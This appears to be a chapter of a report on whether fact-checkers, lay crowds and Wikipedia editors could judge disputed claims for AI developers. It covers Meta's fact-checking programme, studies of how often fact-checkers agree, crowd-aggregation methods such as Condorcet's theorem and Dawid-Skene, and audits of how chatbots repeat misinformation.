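Among the outside bodies a developer could turn to, fact-checking organisations have the most experience of ruling on disputed claims for technology companies. They are newsrooms, charities and companies whose staff test public claims against evidence and publish what they find. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has paid them to rate posts since 2016, so there is a long record of what they can do and what happens when the company paying them changes its policy.

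### How Full Fact checks a claim

Most claims never reach a fact-checker. In a submission to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, the British charity Full Fact said that more than 200,000 claims could potentially be checked on any given day. Its software narrows these to about 30. According to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network, engineers built an early version in 2019 by training BERT, a Google language model, on tens of thousands of sentences that people had labelled. The software picks out checkable statements and detects old claims in new wording.

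Full Fact then uses another model to estimate which claims could do the most harm. The estimate depends on whether a claim could substantially mislead people about the facts, whether enough people would believe it, and whether those people would have the means and motivation to act on it. Staff make the final choice. An AI developer would probably want a different selection, because a language model can also learn false claims that few people believe and disputed claims with no practical consequences. Full Fact has little reason to spend a day checking either kind.

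Full Fact's *How we fact check* describes the rest of the procedure. A researcher works out what the speaker meant, including any unstated assumption, because accurate figures can support a misleading point. Unless the claim's source is obvious, the researcher contacts the speaker to ask for it and offer a right of reply. The researcher then looks for at least two sources on the central claim, preferring data tables and legal documents to press releases, and consults named experts when necessary. A second researcher reviews the article before publication, and the director may read it too if the topic is politically sensitive. If the claim is wrong, Full Fact asks the politician or journalist to correct the record.

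Suppose Full Fact took up the California governor's "ZERO job loss" announcement. A researcher would ask the governor's office for its evidence, receive the Berkeley working paper, and find the Clemens study, which contradicts it. An economist could explain why the studies differ. The article could set all this out without deciding which study is right, because Full Fact writes its conclusions in sentences and doesn't use a rating scale on its own site. This is close to what Evans and colleagues wanted from an evaluator. But it takes skilled people a long time, and an article is harder for a computer to use than a score.

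### Meta's contract with fact-checkers

Meta's fact-checking programme began in December 2016 and covered ten countries by April 2018, according to Poynter (2018), the journalism institute's news site. Meta pays the organisations to rate posts, defines the ratings and decides how each rating affects a post. The fact-checkers decide which rating a post deserves, and Meta promises in *Content ratings fact-checkers use* that it does not change their ratings.

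To take part, an organisation must be certified by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) or, in Europe, by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. The IFCN's code of principles requires members to be nonpartisan, be open about their sources, funding and methods, and correct mistakes honestly. The Poynter Institute runs the IFCN and also owns PolitiFact, one of the best-known American fact-checkers, so the IFCN is not entirely separate from the organisations it certifies.

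According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, software looks for posts likely to be false, using signals such as comments expressing disbelief. Fact-checkers can also find posts themselves. They then choose one of six ratings.

| Rating | What it covers | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| False | No basis in fact, such as a fake quote | Adds a notice and sharply reduces distribution |
| Altered | Misleadingly edited or synthetic media | Adds a notice and sharply reduces distribution |
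| Partly False | Some inaccuracies, or a mix of true and false claims | Adds a notice and reduces distribution less |
| Missing Context | Implies a false claim without stating it | Adds a notice, generally without reducing distribution in feeds |
| Satire | Satire that a reasonable user might not recognise | Attaches the fact-checker's article on Facebook |
| True | Nothing inaccurate or misleading | Attaches the fact-checker's article on Facebook |

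The first four ratings also bar a post from advertisements. According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered content face further restrictions for 90 days. All their posts appear lower in other people's feeds, and pages and groups cannot earn money or advertise. A fact-checker's verdict could therefore cost a publisher income, which made disputes over ratings more bitter.

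Meta does not remove a post just because a fact-checker has rated it. *From moderation to chaos* (Cazzamatta, 2026) examined 2,053 articles in which 16 of Meta's partners in eight European and Latin American countries debunked false content. Most of the content either got a label or stayed online without one, and about 30% disappeared. Fact-checkers could not delete anything, although Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has associated them with censorship.

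The software copies a rating to identical and nearly identical posts, but generally not to posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true. This limit is sensible and would matter even more for a language model, which rarely repeats anyone's exact words.

The programme also avoided much of political argument. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* describes its main target as viral hoaxes and exempts opinion and politicians' speech, although an opinion based on false information can still receive a rating. Poynter (2022) reported that an internal memo in November 2022 confirmed the exemption would cover Donald Trump, who had just announced his candidacy for president. Meta argued that political speech is already the most scrutinised kind in countries with a free press. A governor's post about "ZERO job loss" would have been exempt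 on the same grounds, so we can learn little from Meta's record about how fact-checkers would handle the claims a developer finds hardest.

In January 2025, PolitiFact described an appeals process in which a person whose post had received a rating could appeal, correct the post and have the rating removed if the appeal had merit. Appeals went to the organisation that had issued the rating. Meta would not overrule that organisation, and no independent body sat above it. This protected fact-checkers from pressure by Meta but left them to judge their own mistakes.

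### How the programme ended in the United States

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with Community Notes. According to MPR News' *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes* (2025), Meta said that expert fact-checkers had their own biases and had ended up checking too much content. Meta had written the rating guidelines and the penalties itself, so the second complaint was partly about its own design. Meta began testing the notes that March and shut down the programme about three weeks later, when the first notes became public.

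Meta's fact-checking partnerships have largely continued outside the United States. In March 2026 the Oversight Board warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that expansion posed risks in repressive countries, during some elections, and in ongoing crises and conflicts. Engadget noted in *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks* that the board neither endorsed nor opposed expansion, but cautioned against ending the partnerships. In its June 2026 reply, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta promised to consider the board's criteria and keep the board informed, and classed this as implementing the recommendation "in part".

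Three months later, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It said that fact-checking would continue unchanged during the test and that no notes would be visible yet. It hoped to replace the fact-checkers once it was confident in the notes. *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) adds that Meta gave no date and left out Brazil, its largest market in the region. According to *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Engadget, 2026), the IFCN objected that the list included Nicaragua, which has abolished elections, and Venezuela, which has long been unstable.

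Meta says that its Community Notes in America now label twice as many posts a day as fact-checkers did. The notes are mostly on different posts from the ones fact-checkers review. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had checked since April 2025. The posts without notes included some with false claims about children's vaccines.

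### How often fact-checkers agree

Researchers usually assess fact-checkers by measuring whether two organisations reach the same verdict on the same claim. If they contradict each other, at least one is probably wrong or they are answering different questions, but agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is right.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared 1,178 checks from PolitiFact with 325 from the Washington Post's Fact Checker, all of statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. Two people decided which statements matched and found 77 pairs. Those pairs account for 154 of the 1,503 checks, or about one in ten, so only one of the two organisations had checked most of the statements.

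The two organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, which PolitiFact would call "Half True" or "Mostly False". When Hillary Clinton claimed never to have run a negative advertisement about Bernie Sanders, for example, the Post gave the claim one Pinocchio, its mildest mark for a misleading statement, while PolitiFact rated it False. Lim found that such differences often came more from judgements about how much an inaccuracy mattered than from disagreement about the facts.

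An earlier draft of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave the overall agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of claims on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two fact-checkers each call 70% of claims false and agree on 80% of all claims. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. A kappa that sounds like a coin toss can therefore go with agreement on four claims in five. Lim's draft still judged it much lower than social scientists accept when they code data.

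A later study by Sian Lee and colleagues looks far more favourable. They used software to match claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes, a site best known for investigating rumours, had checked in articles published between January 2016 and August 2022. Their appendix, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement* (2023), reports 749 matches out of 11,639 claims, about 6.4%. The ratings were the same in 521 cases and different in 228. The researchers examined the 228 by hand and found only one real contradiction after allowing for differences in rating scales, the date of the check and which part of a claim each organisation had examined.

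One contradiction in 749 pairs is impressive, but a developer who downloads the ratings would find 228 conflicting pairs, or 30% of the total, unless someone repeated the manual work.

The choice of claims explains much of the gap between the two studies. Campaign statements often stretch a real statistic to support a doubtful conclusion. Many viral rumours, by contrast, are invented, and two competent researchers will usually agree that a photograph is fake. Rating scales explain some of the rest. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, separated the two effects by comparing how the Post and PolitiFact treated statements by Trump as president. The Post checked 77.4% of the statements that PolitiFact checked, a far greater overlap than Lim found, probably because the Post kept a running database of Trump's false claims. The organisations agreed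 moderately on how deceptive a statement was and almost completely on whether it was true or false.

Whole articles are harder to rate than single claims. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site critical of fact-checkers, cites a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated the same 207 articles and were unanimous on only 49.3% of them. This figure may be more relevant to a developer who filters training text than the near-perfect agreement on rumours, because training text mostly comes in whole pages.

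### The argument over method

Political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) that fact-checking has deeper problems than inconsistent ratings. They objected that fact-checkers hand-pick the statements they check, so the ratings can't show how honest a politician is. They also objected to fact-checkers giving a single rating to a statement that contains several facts, rating predictions before anyone can know whether they are true, and treating claims about cause and effect as though anyone could look up the answer. In Uscinski and Butler's view, these practices share a naive assumption that political facts are unambiguous, so that a politician who disagrees with the fact-checker must be lying.

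Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied in 2015 that Uscinski and Butler had made the mistake they were criticising. She said they had taken their examples from various news outlets, some of which did not check facts regularly or by a consistent method, and had generalised from anecdotes without counting how common the faults were. Her own study found high consistency among dedicated fact-checkers. She also argued that politicians sometimes unambiguously deceive people, and that someone should point this out.

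Uscinski answered that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since fact-checkers might agree because they share a political outlook rather than because they have all found the truth. He is right that they can agree and still be wrong. For example, those who consult the same expert can share a mistake, just as SimpleQA's trainers could. But a shared political outlook is a poor explanation for agreement that a photograph is five years old, because anyone can look up the original.

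The strength of the critique therefore depends on the claim. It is weak against checks of fake quotes and altered videos, which make up a good part of the work today. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated content alone accounts for nearly a quarter of what the organisation checks. The critique is much stronger against checks of minimum-wage claims such as "the policy cost no jobs", because economists still dispute this claim about cause and effect. A careful article can explain the dispute, but a rating of "Half True" could mean that the claim is half right, that the evidence is divided, or that the fact-checker is unsure.

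Many fact-checkers accept part of the criticism. Poynter (2017) described giving a rating as an editorial method, not a scientific one, and warned that editors' standards may drift over time. In the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs*, Lucas Graves, who studies fact-checking, advises organisations to present ratings only as the good-faith judgement of experienced journalists. That is reasonable advice for readers, but a developer who turns the ratings into a data set removes this qualification.

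### Who trusts fact-checkers

In the United States, trust in fact-checkers depends heavily on party. A 2019 Pew Research Center survey found that 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers tended to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. Among all adults, opinion was almost evenly split. The survey is old, and the political fight over fact-checking has become harsher since.

In a 2020 study of six European countries, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues found that people viewed fact-checking more favourably in Sweden and Germany than in Italy, Spain, France and Poland, and that views also divided along political lines within countries. In Britain, Focaldata's *Misinformation in the Age of AI* (2026) concluded from a survey and a study of parliamentary debates that a decade of attempts to counter misinformation had made little difference. That conclusion covers a whole range of policies,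 not just fact-checking, and fact-checkers never had the staff to solve the problem alone.

Distrust of fact-checkers doesn't show that they are biased, and neither does a tally of their ratings. Imagine two parties whose politicians each make 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. A fact-checker examines 50 suspicious claims from the first party and finds 40 false, then examines 50 less carefully chosen claims from the second and finds 20 false. The published ratings make the first party look twice as dishonest, although both parties made the same number of false claims. The first party's supporters could fairly complain about the tally even if all 100 verdicts were correct.

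Full Fact's submission to the Oversight Board cites research in which labels reduced belief in false posts even among people who distrusted the labels' source, and in which fact-checkers were the most trusted source of labels on social media. A chatbot's user often sees no label. If a developer trains a model on fact-checkers' verdicts, a user who would have rejected PolitiFact's judgement may accept it from the chatbot without knowing where it came from. That may spread accurate information further, but it avoids the question of whether fact-checkers are legitimate arbiters.

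### Money and political pressure

Meta had power over its fact-checkers even without changing their verdicts, because it could end their contracts. Its programme was one of the largest sources of income for many organisations. Google, another major funder, ended its support for Full Fact in October 2025. Full Fact (2025) had already warned in its annual report that many fact-checking organisations around the world might not survive. The mood was a little better at the profession's annual conference in June 2026, where Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, reported money trouble and obstruction by governments, but also a sense that the movement had survived.

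A developer that hired fact-checkers would create the same dependence. If one company provided half of an organisation's income, the fact-checkers might hesitate to rule that the company's chatbot had harmed someone. Full Fact discloses when it checks a claim by one of its funders or trustees, which lets readers discount the verdict but doesn't remove the incentive. Having several developers pay into a common fund would reduce that incentive, because no single developer could bankrupt the fact-checkers by leaving.

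Governments have other means of pressure. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the US State Department had told its consulates to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking or content moderation, and to consider refusing those it held responsible for censorship. European officials have instead pushed for more fact-checking. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* that Meta and TikTok had agreed in August 2026, under EU pressure, to fact-check misinformation about Spain's border at Ceuta, where a surge of people in July had left nearly 100 dead. There were good reasons to act quickly, but officials with a stake in how the public saw the border had influenced which claims would be checked, even if they had no say over the verdicts.

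The dispute between NewsGuard and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows how such pressure can reach a company that sells to AI developers. NewsGuard is an American company that rates the reliability of news sites and keeps a catalogue of false claims. Advertisers buy its ratings to avoid advertising on unreliable sites, and some conservative outlets with low ratings accuse it of bias. In 2025 the FTC demanded documents from NewsGuard during an investigation into advertising boycotts. It also approved a merger between two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that the new company would not direct advertising according to political viewpoint. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC had aimed the condition at its business and was punishing it for protected speech.

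The FTC has a legitimate interest in stopping advertising agencies from colluding, and a rating that steers money away from publishers deserves scrutiny. But a rating of a news site's reliability is also an opinion about journalism, and American law strongly protects such opinions. Even before any court settles the dispute, an AI developer that wants federal contracts, and already has to show agencies that its models are ideologically neutral, has a reason to avoid a supplier that the government is investigating.

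NewsGuard has its own commercial stake, because its audits of chatbots advertise the need for the data it sells. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. For a test a year later, NewsGuard researchers and the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted, and NPR analysed the answers using NewsGuard's fact-checks as the answer key. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different questions, so they don't show how much chatbots improved. But it counts in NewsGuard's favour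 that it helped to produce a result that weakened the case for buying its data.

### Fact-checks as data for AI

Developers and researchers like fact-checks because each one pairs a claim with a verdict. To use them for training or testing, they usually reduce the verdicts to a few labels. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so with only two labels, someone has to decide where "Half True" goes. If one fact-checker rates a claim "Half True" and another rates it "Mostly False", their verdicts get opposite labels when the dividing line falls between those ratings, and the same label when it falls anywhere else, which removes the disagreement from the data. Lim found that fact-checkers agreed least in this part of the scale.

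Written conclusions can lose more of their meaning when a database reduces them to labels. In March 2026, Full Fact examined videos claiming that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had said Britain had "lost its moral compass", and that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had banned him from the country in return. Full Fact concluded that the audio was almost certainly AI-generated, though it could not rule out another method, such as an impersonator. CIMPLE Explorer, a research database of fact-checks, labels the verdict "not verifiable". Full Fact was unsure only about how the audio was faked, but the label suggests doubt about whether the ban happened. A developer who removed only claims labelled false would keep this one.

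Verdicts also go out of date. A fact-check of job losses from California's $20 wage, written in the policy's first summer, would have predated both the Clemens and Dube studies. Even if it described the evidence fairly at the time, it could be a poor answer now. Unless the data set records the date, a model may learn an old verdict of "unproven" as permanently true.

Fact-checkers have issued no verdict on many claims. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* found that national organisations covered only some of the high-profile state and local races in the 2022 elections. Full Fact concentrates on subjects that British voters tell pollsters they care about, such as crime, immigration, health and the economy, which leaves out most of science and history. At its height, Meta's programme covered more than 60 languages with fewer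 than 100 organisations, so many languages had only one or two. If Meta withdraws the programme from Latin America, there may be fewer verdicts in Spanish too.

Even when a relevant verdict exists, a search may miss it. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Reliable?* (2024), an evaluation of Google's fact-check search tool, found that differently worded claims about the same issue were likely to return different results. A chatbot that looks up verdicts has the same problem, because its users don't phrase their questions like headlines.

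Full Fact has tested how chatbots use its work by asking them about a claim before and after it publishes a check. In its submission to the Oversight Board, it reported that the major models almost always used its checks within hours, though sometimes without credit. In its August 2026 analysis, however, several models repeated misinformation about faked images and false stories both before and after its articles appeared, and Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months. Faster fact-checking could reduce the errors made before publication, which occur partly because there is no verdict yet. More fact-checkers would not fix the later errors, because the chatbot failed to find an available verdict or gave it too little weight.

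The test's questions were about material that was already fooling people, so we can't infer from its 39 errors how often chatbots are wrong in general. Other newsrooms may also have debunked a claim on the same day, so an improved answer may not be due to Full Fact alone.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. No model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. More common faults were outdated figures given as current and rules from one part of the UK given as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact wrote both the benchmark answers and many of the articles that chatbots search, so a model that relies on Full Fact may have an advantage in its test. Full Fact has been unable to find out whether any developer also trains on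 those articles, because the large platforms have told it little about how they use its work.

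## What groups of lay people can judge

There are too few fact-checkers to rule on most claims, but a developer can recruit thousands of lay people within days. Each is likely to be less reliable than a professional. Pooling their answers can make up for much of this weakness, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority can be trusted more than a single judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each judge has the same probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. For an odd number of judges *n*, that chance is

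P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time.

| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
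|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column shows that if a claim fools most people, asking more of them makes the group more likely to get it wrong. People who invent false stories try to write such claims.

### What happens when judges share mistakes

The theorem also requires independence, but judges who vote in secret and never meet can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence. For example, a thousand people who each look alone at an old photograph with a false caption could all be misled by the caption. The Stanford entry calls such influences common causes, and includes shared language, concepts and methods among them.

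Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one judge's error reveals nothing about another's and 1 if the judges always err together. Suppose each judgement has variance σ². *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a paper on how organisations combine judgements, gives the variance of the average of *n* equally correlated judgements as

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

The average of *m* independent judgements has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judges:

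*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

For 25 judges with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 25/5.8, or about 4. The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to majority votes, but the loss is large. Even five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority only 68% of the time, compared with 85% for 25 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five at a correlation of 0.2, so recruiting more people soon stops helping.

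Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how correlated people's errors are from data sets in which 100 people had judged each of several thousand short language puzzles, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Ten human labels carried about as much information as four to six independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate counts the majority's answer as correct, so it misses mistakes that most people made. The puzzles also had nothing to do with politics, and errors are probably more correlated when raters get their news from the same few outlets.

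An average can also hide the claims on which a crowd does badly. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on ordinary claims and 20% of the time on misleading ones, and that 30% of claims are misleading. A majority vote of 25 such raters would be right on nearly all the ordinary claims and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so it would be right about 70% of the time. Adding raters would not improve this. Condorcet's formula, applied to each rater's overall accuracy of 62%, would predict about 89%. The claims that a developer most needs help with may well be the misleading ones.

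### Two better ways of pooling answers

A simple majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to weight raters by reliability without knowing any of the right answers. They were studying errors in patient records, where nobody knew the patient's true response.

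Their method starts with a guess at each answer, such as the majority answer. It then estimates how often each rater matches those guesses, separately for each type of answer, and uses these estimates to calculate new probabilities for the answers. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a small example of the second step. They were labelling the meanings of words, but the numbers work equally well for factual claims. Suppose 20% of claims are false, and three raters have these habits:

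| Rater | Calls a false claim false | Calls a true claim false | Verdict on a new claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | False |
| B | 65% | 30% | False |
| C | 90% | 20% | True |

The majority says the claim is false. To compare the two possibilities, multiply the share of claims of each type by the probability that each rater would give the verdict shown:

- If the claim is false: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975.
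- If the claim is true: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768.

The probability that the claim is false is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. Rater C outweighs the other two because A and B often reject true claims, and most claims are true. The method can also use answers from a rater who is consistently wrong, but a rater who gives the same answer to every claim has no influence.

The method has a serious weakness with contested facts because it infers raters' reliability from their agreement. If most raters share a false belief, it will rate the few who know better as unreliable and give their answers less weight. Passonneau and Carpenter note that it can't distinguish true answers from lies if too many raters are adversarial. Kohli found that shared honest mistakes can also make it fail. When he applied it to nine AI judges with highly correlated errors, it was right on 70.7% of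 one set of puzzles, slightly below the 72.0% for a plain majority. A developer can reduce the risk by mixing in claims with known answers to test the raters, but someone has to settle those answers first.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a method meant to find the right answer when only a minority knows it. They ask people what the answer is and what share of other people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call *surprisingly popular*.

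The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. Suppose 60% answer yes, but people predict on average that 75% will. "No" is then more popular than predicted, so the rule picks it, which is correct.

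Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted nearly even splits, which left little room for the rule to differ from a majority vote.

The rule depends on people in the minority having evidence that others lack, but on contested subjects they may have a rumour instead. If 10% of respondents believe that a vaccine contains microchips, and respondents predict on average that 5% will, the microchip theory is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. People can also cheat by predicting low support for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents under a scoring system that rewards honesty, but someone with a political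 motive may not care about the payment.

### Can a crowd match fact-checkers?

In 2021, two research groups tested crowds on news articles and came to different conclusions. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reported the favourable result. The study used 207 articles from Facebook, whose software had picked them out because they looked likely to be false, were spreading widely, or concerned health or civic affairs. The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed each of them the headline and opening lines of 20 articles. Half of the raters also saw each article's publisher. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles, spending up to half an hour on each.

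The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When raters saw the publisher's name, the average rating of a politically balanced crowd of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average rating at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 raters, the correlation reached 0.66. Each rating took about 36 seconds, so ten ratings of an article cost roughly $0.90.

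The comparison slightly favors the crowd. Averaging three fact-checkers' ratings removes some of their individual quirks, which makes the average easier to match than any one fact-checker's ratings. If the three fact-checkers' ratings were about equally spread out, a correlation of 0.66 with their average is equivalent to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. That is somewhat below the 0.62 between fact-checkers, but still impressive for people who spent half a minute on a headline.

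The crowds were less useful on articles that fact-checkers disagreed about. Allen and colleagues used the ratings of 26-person crowds to sort articles into true and not true, and compared the results with the most common verdict among three fact-checkers. The crowds matched that verdict about 83% of the time when all three fact-checkers agreed and 74% of the time when they did not. A developer can't know in advance which articles fact-checkers would agree on.

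The less favourable result came from a study by William Godel and colleagues at New York University, two of whom describe it in *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021). The team took the most popular new articles from websites known to publish false stories and sent them to professional fact-checkers and about 90 American adults, who all had to respond within 72 hours of publication. Members of the public gave 12,883 ratings of 135 articles.

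Individual fact-checkers agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time, which the researchers used as a benchmark. Ordinary crowds agreed with the fact-checkers less than 63% of the time, even when the crowds were politically balanced. Crowds of people with high political knowledge agreed 64% of the time. The best machine-learning method for combining the answers reached 68%, just short of the 69.4% benchmark for the articles used in that test.

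Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the difference. Their articles all came from unreliable sites, while Facebook's included mainstream news, which they have found easier for ordinary people to judge. Their articles were also new, whereas many of Facebook's were months or years old and other people had already established the facts. Finally, their raters saw the full article instead of the headline and opening.

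The first two reasons are convincing, but the third probably has the opposite effect. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, a series of experiments on fresh stories, found that people judged news better when they could read the full article. If so, Allen's raters did well despite seeing less. The two studies also scored crowds differently, one by correlation and the other by matching verdicts, so we can't compare their numbers directly.

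In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues tested whether raters judge articles better after looking at evidence. Groups of liberal and conservative raters judged 374 articles. Some only read the article, some also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and others reviewed links that the searchers had collected. Both kinds of research reduced partisan disagreement, and searching brought the ratings closest to those of journalists. A panel of 16 or more searchers predicted another journalist's rating better than a panel of three journalists did. According to the University of Michigan's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023), Resnick concluded that lay judgements could stand in for the ground truth where journalists are too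 expensive or unavailable, but only if the raters search first.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) found across five experiments that searching online made people more likely to believe false news. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality results. In the experiments on newly published stories, encouraging people to search increased their belief in both true and false news.

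These findings conflict less than they seem to. Searching helps if someone has already published good evidence and the search engine finds it, but soon after a false story appears, the only matching pages may be copies of it. Pooling the answers would not solve this, because people who find the same bad pages make correlated errors. Resnick's raters also had to submit a link, which may have made them search more carefully than people who were only encouraged to search.

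*Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the wider research and reached a conclusion favourable to crowds, though three of the four people who wrote it had also worked on the Allen study. The evidence supports using crowds to judge older claims that competent journalists could settle with a search. But all these studies measure agreement with fact-checkers or journalists, so they provide little evidence about claims on which those professionals may themselves be wrong or divided.

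Asking 25 people to look up whether California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers destroyed jobs would not settle the question. Some would find the governor's announcement, and others would find an estimate of heavy losses. Their votes would mostly reflect which page they had found or trusted. It would be more useful for a developer to treat a 13 to 12 vote as a sign that the claim is disputed than as a verdict.

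Crowds have more legitimacy than fact-checkers because a developer can recruit equal numbers from each party. In the Allen study, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a balanced crowd did about as well as an all-Democrat one. Recruiting raters and assigning them articles at random also makes it difficult for an organised group to capture the crowd, since the developer would have to invite many of its members. But balancing parties doesn't protect ethnic minorities. Allen and colleagues warn that a majority could certify falsehoods about a minority too small to outvote it. Community Notes tries to avoid simple majority rule by favouring notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

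### Wikipedia, a crowd that argues

Wikipedia's volunteers are mostly lay people too, but they settle disputes mainly by discussion. Under the site's rules, they must rely on what reliable sources have published and may not add their own research. An article should describe the significant views in proportion to their prominence in those sources. As with OpenAI's rule on objectivity, someone therefore has to decide which sources are reliable. English Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of their decisions about frequently discussed outlets, and in 2017 they decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, was generally unreliable.

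Suppose one editor writes that California's $20 wage cost no jobs, citing the governor, and another deletes the sentence. They should first discuss it on the article's talk page, which anyone can read. If they can't agree, they can ask an uninvolved editor for an opinion or open a *request for comment*, which invites comments from the wider community and often runs for about a month. Someone who took no part in the argument may then summarise the result, and should weigh the arguments against Wikipedia's rules instead of counting votes. The article will probably end up citing both the Clemens and Dube studies and attributing each finding to the researchers who made it.

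English Wikipedia also has an elected Arbitration Committee, which deals with editors' conduct and can ban people who repeatedly break the rules. It does not arbitrate facts. No one has the final word on what an article says, so editors can reopen a question when new evidence appears.

This procedure meets several of the conditions that Evans and colleagues set for an evaluating institution. Anyone can present evidence, the reasoning is public, and mistakes are easy to reverse. But people with more time and persistence have an advantage in discussions, and an article can be only as good as its published sources. If newspapers repeat an error, Wikipedia's rules may keep it in an article even when an editor knows better. Sometimes a journalist copies a mistake from Wikipedia, and an editor then cites the journalist's article as proof.

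Wikipedia's accuracy has held up reasonably well in comparisons with conventional encyclopedias. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to review 42 science entries and counted about four inaccuracies per entry in Wikipedia and three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose publisher disputed the method. The comparison is old and covered only science, so it is weak evidence of how well Wikipedia handles political disputes.

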